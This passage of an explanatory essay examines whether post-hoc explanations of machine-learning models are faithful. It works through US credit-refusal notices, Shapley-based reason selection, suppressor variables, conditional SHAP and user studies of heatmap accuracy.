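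This view also explains some apparent failures. PGI gave a reasonable measure of how small changes affect the prediction. Fake-CAM does mark enough of the image to preserve the prediction, so the metric that rewards it is measuring correctly, but the measurement isn't useful. Treating these results as measurement errors would lead researchers to refine the metrics when they need to measure something else.

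Measurement error still explains part of the disagreement. Tomsett and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the network loses a pixel, but they got different answers depending on whether they replaced pixels with the average colour or with random colours. Rankings that change with the replacement value also reflect measurement error when the evaluator has no particular interest in black or blur. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this and say that the choice of replacement can be part of the question or part of the error, depending on the setting. They prove that different questions can reverse a ranking, but don't show how often this happens with real networks. None of these studies separates measurement error from differences in the question. An evaluator could start to do so by fixing the claim and varying only what shouldn't matter to it, such as the random seed or the choice between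 equally acceptable fills, because any disagreement that remains is error.

Saying that metrics are used to answer different questions also carries a risk, because almost any metric can then be defended as the answer to some question. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to justify their choice of question by the explanation's purpose, and they apply this approach to the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit.

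## Reasons for refusing credit under US law

When US lenders refuse someone credit, they send a letter called an adverse action notice. These notices are a good test of what faithfulness requires in practice, because the reasons given must by law be accurate, but lenders can choose how to select them.

### What a lender must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, through its implementing rules in Regulation B, requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness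 the applicant may not see, such as the age of a car, so the reasons have to be faithful even when they aren't plausible.

A lender can write "length of residence" in the notice without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, and doesn't have to give any amounts. The regulation sets no number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The accuracy requirement therefore applies mainly to the choice of factors. These must reflect the whole decision, so a lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy, whatever an attribution for its scoring model shows.

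The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), which stated that lenders still had to give specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew this circular and a later one on its sample notice forms, along with many other guidance documents. In its Federal Register announcement (2025), the bureau gave only general grounds, such as reducing compliance burdens, and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". It also said that it was cutting back its enforcement.

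Lenders must still send accurate notices. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test", under which people could challenge a neutral lending rule because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. This final rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). It amends other parts of Regulation B but not the section on notices. A separate rule from May 2026, summarized in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, dropped reasons for denial from the data that lenders collect on small-business loans, but it doesn't change what a lender has to tell an applicant.

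### Dividing the difference in score

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues propose a way to select the reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It applies to a model that estimates the probability of default and refuses applicants above a threshold. The lender picks a reference profile that the model would approve, calculates the difference in log-odds between the applicant and that profile, and divides it among the factors using Shapley values. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

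A factor counts as absent when it has the reference profile's value, so the lender runs the model on mixtures of the applicant's profile and the reference profile. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for this purpose because a linear model fitted near the applicant may be inaccurate at a distant reference profile.

For a scorecard that just adds up points, Shapley values can reproduce a method that the official interpretation accepts. That method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and reports the largest shortfalls. On such a scorecard, a factor's Shapley value is the difference between the applicant's points and a reference applicant's points on that factor. A lender that uses each of those passing applicants as a reference and averages the results will get the same shortfalls. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for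 Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes this kind of averaging over approved references. But if the factors interact, a factor no longer has points of its own to compare, and the interpretation gives no method for that case.

Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten factors and a refusal threshold of 25%. They constrained their neural network so that, for example, more late payments could never lower the estimated risk. This is a sound way to get sensible reasons because it changes the model rather than the explanation. The constrained network predicted defaults at least as well as an unconstrained one.

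One applicant had an estimated risk of 85.8%. The factors with the largest shares were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (1.850) and the amount past due (1.712), so a notice giving two reasons would have described the same problem twice. When Nair and colleagues grouped related factors, late payment had a share of 4.476 and the age of the credit history had 1.785, so the notice would name two different problems. Grouping also avoids running the model on unlikely combinations, such as an applicant with several late accounts but nothing past due.

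The three late-payment factors' separate shares added up to 4.546, slightly more than the group's share of 4.476. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* warns that lenders can't generally get a group's Shapley value by adding up its members' values. Grouping also makes the reason less specific. If a group of factors about revolving credit gets a large share, the lender still doesn't know whether to name high utilization (using much of the available credit), a high balance or a low limit.

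### Choosing the approved profile

Another applicant in the simulation had an estimated risk of 29.4%, only just too high. The reference profile, set at the 75th percentile of each factor, had a risk of 1.6%. In log-odds, the applicant was at −0.876, the threshold at −1.099 and the reference at −4.117. The part of the difference that lay beyond the threshold was therefore

$$\frac{-0.876-(-1.099)}{-0.876-(-4.117)}=\frac{0.223}{3.241}\approx 7\%.$$

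The other 93% separates a very safe borrower from one the lender would barely approve. The age of the credit history got 59.5% of the total, and inquiries in the past year got 31.2%. These shares explain why the applicant is riskier than the very safe borrower. If borrowers who are barely approved also tend to have short credit histories, comparing the applicant with them could rank inquiries first.

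Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and applicants can learn more from a comparison with people who narrowly qualified. The official interpretation's first method also uses such people. These are good arguments, but the law doesn't require such a reference. The interpretation's second method compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, including those refused, and the interpretation also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to either one's.

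The closest approved profile isn't necessarily the best reference, either. Nair and colleagues mention the nearest point on the decision boundary, which shows the applicant the smallest change that would have been enough. But that point may differ from the applicant in only one factor, and any factor on which the two match gets a share of zero, so the notice could omit a serious weakness that they have in common. Another of their options is to vary only the factors that an applicant can readily change. This gives useful advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the ban on leaving out a principal reason.

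A lender that can choose any reference can also easily keep a factor out of the notice, by choosing an approved profile with the same value for that factor. Congress wanted these notices partly because it thought lenders who have to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this deterrent mainly targets deliberate discrimination, which is still illegal after the 2026 rule. The ease of hiding a factor is therefore a strong argument for making lenders fix their rule for choosing references in advance. Even that may not stop a determined lender, who could train a model to behave differently on the artificial mixtures of two profiles. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues used a similar method to fool LIME and SHAP.

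### Factors that act together

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the procedure selects unhelpful reasons. A short credit history and high utilization raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The applicant has all four problems and the reference has none. The Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving history and utilization 2 each, so a two-reason notice names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the utilization alone would remove the full 4. If the utilization figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

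They then consider the reverse case, a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. Suppose that a short history or high utilization is enough to add 4, and having both adds nothing more. The Shapley values are still 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, but the effects of correcting the applicant's record are quite different:

| Corrected factors | Drop if the penalty needs both | Drop if either triggers the penalty |
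|---|---|---|
| History | 4 | 0 |
| Utilization | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| History and utilization | 4 | 4 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| History and delinquency | 7 | 3 |

An alternative is to rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. When the penalty needs both factors, history and utilization rank highest. But correcting both removes only 4 points, less than the 5.5 from correcting delinquency and inquiries, because the ranking counts the same 4 points twice. The best pair is delinquency with either history or utilization, which removes 7 points, but neither ranking puts such a pair at the top. When either factor is enough to trigger the penalty, correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets credit for it. If that penalty were 10 points instead of 4, the notice would omit the largest cause of the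 refusal.

The choice of reference also affects this. If the penalty needs both factors and the approved profile also has high utilization, history gets all 4 and utilization gets 0. The notice then lists history and delinquency, which are the best pair to correct, but it gives the applicant no reason to check the utilization figure.

A lender can't settle the question by testing its notices with just any faithfulness metric. Shanklin and colleagues prove that reporting the $k$ largest Shapley shares is equivalent to choosing the notice $N$ with the highest value of

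$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x)-s\big(x^{\setminus D}\big),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\right).$$

Here $s(x)$ is the applicant's log-odds of default, and $x^{\setminus D}$ is the application with a random group of factors $D$ reset to the reference values. This measure is faithfulness correlation with two changes: it uses Kernel SHAP's weights, and it replaces the summed importance values with the share of named factors that are reset. The procedure's own notices always get the best possible result on this measure, so a good result wouldn't help justify the procedure. When the penalty needs both history and utilization, comprehensiveness with removed factors set to the reference values would instead give a higher score to a notice that names delinquency and one of those two.

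Shanklin and colleagues use their three-part analysis of metrics to ask which treatment of joint effects the law supports. The Shapley ranking fits if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the difference in score, but Regulation B doesn't define the term that way. The notices are also meant to help applicants improve their records and correct errors. Someone with a single wrong entry in a credit file needs to know the effect of correcting that entry alone, which counts against splitting a joint effect. But this can't be the rule for every notice, because when two factors are present and either is enough to trigger the penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place.

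Neither ranking serves the aim of discouraging discrimination better than the other. If a model penalizes members of a protected group only when their utilization is high, the Shapley value assigns just half the penalty to group membership, which may push it off the list of reasons. If the model penalizes either group membership or high utilization, correcting one factor at a time gives group membership no effect for an applicant who has both.

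A lender could avoid some of these problems by treating history and utilization as one joint reason. Together they account for 4 in both versions of the model, more than delinquency. The applicant still wouldn't know whether correcting one of them was enough, but the notice would at least point to both entries. The official interpretation doesn't discuss joint reasons. In this small example a lender could also list all four factors, though real models usually have too many for that.

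### How far EU law requires accuracy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court said that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough, but providing a complex formula isn't. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. "Actually applied" requires accuracy, much like the American "actually scored",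 but the court didn't prescribe a test of faithfulness. Its suggestion about different data fits the effects of corrections better than Shapley shares, which are identical for the two penalties in the credit example. Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of some decisions involving high-risk systems, where other EU law doesn't already provide one. It doesn't define how to identify those elements when factors act together.

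## Whether faithfulness is the right target

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still leave out what its reader needs. A loan applicant, for example, can receive an accurate notice of refusal and not learn which entry in their credit file to check. Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters. Some think an explanation is useless without it. Others think that post-hoc methods can't achieve it, that it is the wrong property to measure, or that people should check a model's outputs instead of reading explanations of them.

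### Explanations as evidence about the model

People usually read an explanation to decide something. Shanklin and colleagues give the examples of a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer looking for the spurious feature behind an error. Both use the explanation as evidence about the model, so an unfaithful one could lead the clinician to rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons and the developer to fix a problem the model doesn't have.

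Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, agree that faithfulness is necessary in most cases, but consider it insufficient because an explanation can be correct but too coarse to be useful. They used a language model to classify the claims in 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences. It classified 56% of the papers as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as including a user study. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Almost a quarter had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it, yet about three quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately.

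Feeling helped by an explanation is weak evidence against the need for faithfulness, even though people seem to benefit from explanations without knowing whether they are faithful. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people trusted explanations about equally whether they were genuine or placebos with no useful information.

A better version of the objection is that an unfaithful explanation can sometimes be useful. A heatmap might prompt a radiologist to look again at part of an X-ray and find a tumour there, even if the network never used that region. But the radiologist is then using the heatmap as a hint about the X-ray, which a separate tumour detector could also provide. Faithfulness is necessary when someone uses an explanation to learn about the model, which is what most explanation methods are for.

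### Using a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that faithfulness matters and concludes that post-hoc explanations are the wrong tool for high-stakes decisions. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin recommends using interpretable models instead, which are simple or constrained enough for people to follow how they reach a result.

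A surrogate can closely match a model's predictions and still rely on features the model doesn't use. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce fairly well the scores of one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond these correlations.

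The alternative to COMPAS is a three-rule list that uses only age and the number of past crimes. Rudin reports that it predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of those factors, the chance of at least one error in a person's record is $1-0.99^{130}$, about 73%. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results exposed problems in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

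The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. The 90% argument applies to surrogates built to reproduce predictions, but not to occlusion, which reports a measured change in the score.

A more practical objection is that some tasks have no readable model to switch to. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, note that large language models have no known interpretable-by-design version, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables with meaningful columns. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, which would bar black boxes unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. This seems reasonable for credit scoring or predicting arrests. If a lender has a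 readable model that is just as accurate, its applicants gain little from an unreadable one explained with SHAP.

### Features that help without predicting the outcome

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly readable model can mislead. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues show this in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) with suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome but help a model predict it from another feature. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also varies with age, so the model has to adjust for age to isolate the effect of the disease.

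To put numbers on this, suppose that the disease raises blood pressure by 20 points and that being old also raises it by 20. Half of all people are old, and half of each age group has the disease. A healthy young person has a pressure of 120. This model then identifies every patient correctly, scoring 1 for ill and 0 for healthy:

$$f=\frac{\text{pressure}-120}{20}-\text{old},$$

where "old" is 1 for old patients and 0 for young ones. The SHAP values below fill gaps as if the features were independent, and they add up to the difference between each score and the average score of 0.5.

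| Patient | Pressure | Score | SHAP value of pressure | SHAP value of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 120 | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Young, ill | 140 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Old, healthy | 140 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Old, ill | 160 | 1 | +1 | −0.5 |

For the two patients with a pressure of 140, age receives all of the importance, even though age alone does not predict who is ill. A doctor who knows this might wrongly conclude that the model is faulty, and one who doesn't might wrongly conclude that old age protects against the disease.

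The SHAP values are nevertheless faithful to the model. Changing "old" to "young" in the second healthy patient's record, while leaving the pressure at 140, raises the score from 0 to 1. Removal tests confirm that age matters. Without it, the best possible model is right about pressures of 120 and 160 but does no better than chance at 140, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Retraining the model, as in ROAR, doesn't help, because the information is gone. An explanation that highlights age would therefore do well on these tests.

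A person's blood pressure rises with age. The model subtracts this increase, so the score stays the same as the person ages. The SHAP value for age describes the effect of changing only the age column in a table, but a doctor is likely to read it as a statement about ageing.

The effect can be large. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the outcome is +1 or −1. One feature is the outcome plus noise, and the other is only noise, but the two noises are correlated. The best linear classifier gives the features weights in the ratio

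$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01, so the pure noise gets slightly more weight than the informative feature. Including it raises the accuracy from about 87% to 97%.

Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, a requirement they call the statistical association property. Gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP all lack this property. They argue that without it, users can't rely on an attribution to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or choose what to change in the world. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, it may be discriminating, or it may be removing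 the attribute's influence from another feature.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges one objection, that a suppressor does carry information about the outcome once the other feature is known. Among patients with a pressure of 140, age determines exactly who is ill. The paper also says that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

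The requirement is also too strict for some discoveries. Suppose each of two genes is present in half the population, independently of the other, and a disease occurs when exactly one of them is present. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, so an explanation with the property could not give importance to either, although together they determine who is ill. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary for the purposes they discuss, but a scientist looking for interacting genes would want an explanation that violates it.

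Their Pattern approach, which relates a linear model's score to one feature at a time, does reject suppressors. In the blood pressure example, the model's score is 1 for half of the old patients and half of the young, so age gets zero importance. This is useful for someone asking which features are associated with the disease, but it would badly mislead a developer who took the zero to mean that the age column could be deleted.

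Interpretable models have this problem too, which weakens Rudin's proposal. The blood pressure model is about as readable as a model can be, but its weight of −1 for age can still easily lead a reader to the wrong conclusion. Rudin could answer that readers can see the adjustment in the whole formula but not in one patient's attribution. That is a fair answer for a model with two features, but it is much harder to rely on with twenty.

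### True to the model or true to the data

Haufe and colleagues want explanations to take the data into account. SHAP can do this by filling in missing features conditionally, with values that are likely given the features still present, instead of independently of them. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the independent version for almost all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for managing risk because the independent one runs the model on inputs that never occur.

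In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend the independent version, which they call interventional, for learning about a particular model. They say the conditional version, which they call observational, may be better for learning about the world through the model.

For the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the independent version's ranking. That ranking had to do well because, in a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's independent SHAP value, so no other ranking could lower the log-odds faster. The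 experiment correctly shows which version answers this question, but it isn't separate evidence that the version is better.

For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by the conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by the independent version. This would help a biologist choosing genes for further tests, since which gene the lasso keeps from a group may be arbitrary. They also tried an elastic net, a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and found that it reflected the correlations better even with the independent version. Changing the model can therefore provide some of the benefit of conditional values.

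The conditional version can also reveal indirect dependence. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't an input, but the conditional version gave it importance because it is correlated with the inputs. An auditor could use this effect to look for indirect reliance on a sensitive attribute, but it wouldn't prove such reliance. In Rudin's COMPAS example, people mistakenly took a correlation as evidence that the model used a feature.

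Being truer to the data in this sense doesn't stop suppressors from getting importance. The average score is 0.5 among old people and 0.5 among people with a pressure of 140, but 0 among old people with that pressure. For the old, healthy patient, the conditional SHAP values therefore split the drop equally, giving −0.25 to pressure and −0.25 to age, even though age has no association with the disease.

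### What people take an explanation to mean

The doctor in the blood pressure example goes wrong by taking the SHAP value to mean something it doesn't. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) focus on this mismatch between what an explanation means and how people read it in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They call the requirement of faithfulness, as they had previously defined it, "vague and incomplete".

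The evidence comes from text classifiers with two parts. A selector picks some words, and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers usually consider the selected words a faithful explanation, because the predictor provably had no other input. People who see the selected words assume that the meaning of those words led to the decision.

That assumption can be false. The selector could decide the answer itself and signal it through where it highlights, for instance the start of the text for one class and the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it was possible, they trained another network to guess a classifier's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, the network was right 69.1% of the time for one system and 54.2% for another. This shows that the positions carried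 information about the decision, though it doesn't prove that the predictors used it.

A selector can also hide the basis for its decision without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer is disappointed only that the film is so short. The selector might base its decision on "Iran" but pass on "disappointed", because that word will lead the predictor to the same decision. The highlight looks sensible and is the predictor's only input, but it omits the word that determined the selector's decision.

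They therefore ask for aligned faithfulness, meaning that the model should behave the way people infer from the explanation. For text, they propose making the prediction from the full text first, then selecting words as evidence for it and checking them with the predictor. Readers can interpret the selected words only as evidence for the decision, which is correct, and the original model loses no accuracy.

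The same idea applies to post-hoc attributions. A reader may mistake A's Shapley value in the three-feature model for the effect of removing A. An evaluator who tests only whether the software computed the value correctly will not detect this mistake.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that designing explanations around readers' expectations can make the explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. In principle, aligned faithfulness guards against this, because the explanation still has to be true of the model. A designer can also change readers' expectations instead of the explanation. Rudin, for example, would call many post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", terms that imply less than "explanation" does.

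Relabelling only helps if people pay attention to the label, and Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which even trained professionals misread SHAP. Researchers therefore need to ask readers what they think an explanation means. This is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier view that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on human judgement, because people can report what they take an explanation to mean and a computer can then test whether the model behaves that way.

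### Inaccurate but useful

Scientists often learn from descriptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, which is false of real molecules, but it still shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends post-hoc explanations in a similar way. It describes a successful explanation model as an idealized representation of the black box, and argues that such a model can help the people concerned understand why a system made a decision without having perfect fidelity or using a similar algorithm.

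This is a good answer to the argument that explanations must be wrong, because a description can be wrong in some respect and still be useful. The equally weighted linear fit to the three-feature model misses the true score by 0.25 on every input, but it shows that A and B matter equally and that C matters somewhat less, which may be all a reader wants to know.

People could excuse any error as an idealization. *SIDEs* (2024) gives a cautionary example, a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. This shifted too much of the blame from highways to farms, and RIVM later removed the assumption.

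The gas law and the nitrogen model both contain falsehoods, but the nitrogen model's simplification distorted the comparison people used it to make. By the same standard, the linear fit is acceptable for comparing the average importance of A and C but not for predicting what happens when A disappears, since it predicts a drop of 0.5 and the true drop is 0.

A chemist also knows roughly when the gas law fails, such as at very high pressures, whereas someone looking at a LIME explanation of a deep network usually doesn't know when the explanation fails. Tests of faithfulness are therefore still needed on Fleisher's view, but their purpose changes from measuring overall error to finding out whether the errors affect the question at hand.

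### Whether more faithful explanations help people

Researchers who try to make explanations more faithful usually assume that people will benefit. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption by controlling exactly how correct an explanation was.

The 200 participants saw curves and had to predict whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Each curve wandered at random for 200 time points, except for a 30-point stretch with an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to know where to look. The heatmap showed where the decisive stretch was but not whether it held a peak or a valley, so participants still had to work out the rule.

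Each participant saw heatmaps at one level of correctness. At 100%, the highlighting covered the decisive stretch. At 85%, 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighting sideways so that only that share of it overlapped the decisive stretch, without changing how it looked. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

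| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy in the test | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The result for 85% correct heatmaps was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so these heatmaps may be almost as good as perfect ones or considerably worse.

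Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%, and they interpret the overall pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. The evidence for a threshold is weaker than it looks, because a steady decline that ends at chance would produce much the same results. At 70%, people were already only 4.4 points above guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall. The estimated losses from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points.

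With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct heatmaps seem to have prevented people from discovering the rule at all. Someone who already knew to look for a peak or a valley could probably still have found most of it under a heatmap with 70% overlap.

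Some participants could also predict the AI without understanding it. Of the 23 successful participants in the 100% group, only 12 could describe the right rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Many participants overestimated their own understanding. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group, although hardly any of them could name the rule.

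This is good evidence that large losses of correctness can harm understanding, because participants were randomly assigned and the groups differed systematically only in the heatmap's position. It doesn't show that a poor explanation is worse than none, since every group saw an explanation. The study also didn't use a real model or explanation method. The simulated AI followed a simple rule and was always right, and correctness meant overlap with a known region, so the percentages can't be converted into deletion or infidelity scores.

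Baer and colleagues review three earlier experiments that compared correct explanations with plainly incorrect ones. In one, Morrison and colleagues found that incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at classifying birds. But these experiments measured how well people did the task with the AI's help. A bad explanation could lower their performance by changing how much they trusted the AI, without affecting how well they understood it.

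Other researchers have tested whether real explanation methods that score better also help people more. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found no relationship between explanations' computed scores and how well people classified images with an AI's help. Colin and colleagues (2022) had participants learn from saliency maps and then predict a model's outputs, and found no clear link between how well they predicted and the maps' scores on correctness metrics. On some datasets, people did worse with the explanations that scored better.

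These correlational studies show developers that choosing a method with a higher score may not help people in practice, but they can't show that faithfulness makes no difference. The methods' maps also differ in sharpness, complexity and general appearance, and any of these differences could hide a benefit of faithfulness. The differences in score were often small, and in Nguyen and colleagues' study people could often recognize the image without the map. Finally, a metric that measures faithfulness badly would show no link with understanding even if faithfulness helped a great deal.

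Baer and colleagues' experiment avoids these problems, but its task is artificial. The two kinds of result are compatible. Faithfulness can help people when explanations differ greatly in faithfulness and in nothing else, while the differences between existing methods may be too small, or too mixed up with other properties, to matter. In the small study by Yeh and colleagues, people did much better with an attribution optimized for the question they had to answer, which suggests that what an explanation is faithful about also matters.

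### Checking the output instead

Afroogh and colleagues argue that ordinary users of complex models need to know that an answer is reliable, not how the model reached it, and that domain experts can establish reliability by testing the model. They compare this to acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors have prescribed for decades on the strength of clinical trials, although nobody fully understands how it works. Instead of explanations, they want standard tests for each field, panels of experts, certification and records of how accurate a system has been in different settings.

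They also argue on logical grounds that explaining one model with another is self-defeating. If the second model is completely faithful, the first was already interpretable and the second is unnecessary. If it isn't, explaining how the first two are related takes a third model, then a fourth, and so on. This argument is less convincing than their practical one, because an incomplete explanation doesn't need another model to explain it. To check the claim that removing C lowers the score by 0.4, anyone can remove C and run the model.

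Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias, which is a serious failure. But we can't tell from this figure how much of the harm came from the explanations rather than the biased predictions.

The main weakness of checking outputs is that a model can be right for reasons that won't last. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier would have passed a test of its outputs, although it appeared to rely on irrelevant words such as "Posting". Afroogh and colleagues themselves mention models that predicted sepsis from patterns in a hospital's workflow instead of from the patient's illness. Such a model could pass every test in the hospital where it was trained.

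They could reply that their proposal includes testing in diverse settings, where shortcuts like these should stop working. Such testing may well be more dependable than looking for shortcuts in heatmaps, since Adebayo and colleagues found that gradient methods couldn't reliably reveal unknown ones. But a drop in accuracy at a second hospital shows only that something is wrong. An explanation may suggest what it is, and a further test can then check that.

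Some outputs are also hard to check. A lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and the law entitles that applicant to reasons in any case. Experts checking medical predictions may disagree or share the same blind spots. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that relying on experts could introduce bias, slow deployment and leave people without access to experts worse off.

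Afroogh and colleagues reject the compromise of having experts verify the explanations as well as the outputs. They argue that an expert's approval can't make an unfaithful explanation faithful and would just lend it authority. This is right if the expert only judges whether the explanation looks sensible. But an expert who could change inputs and rerun the model would be testing faithfulness, so the objection wouldn't apply.

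Despite the paper's title, Afroogh and colleagues want developers to keep using LIME, SHAP and gradient methods to debug models, under the name "model-centered interpretability", but to stop presenting the results to the public as reasons. Faithfulness therefore remains as important for developers as before.

### Studying the model's internals

Developers can also study what happens inside a model to settle questions that attributions can't, such as which of two programs with identical attribution scores checks A before B. In neural networks, researchers look for the components that carry out each step. For example, they may replace one internal value with the value it takes on another input and see how the output changes.

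Much of the research on explaining models has moved towards studying their internals. Of the papers from 2023 and 2024 that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 31% were about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the algorithms inside a network. Feature attribution and saliency maps accounted for 18%. Afroogh and colleagues report that developers already use work on internals to correct mistakes, detect harmful requests and steer a model's behaviour.

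As of 2026, these methods still only partly explain how large language models behave. Afroogh and colleagues see a tension between analysing a mechanism in depth and learning something that improves the system. A detailed account of thousands of components would also do little to help a patient or a loan applicant, so someone would have to simplify it and then test the simplified version too.

A model's internals also don't show what a feature means in the world. Inside the blood pressure model, a researcher would find a component that subtracts 1 for old patients. Even a perfect description of that component wouldn't show whether age protects against the disease or only distorts the blood pressure reading, so the researcher would have to look at the patients to find out.
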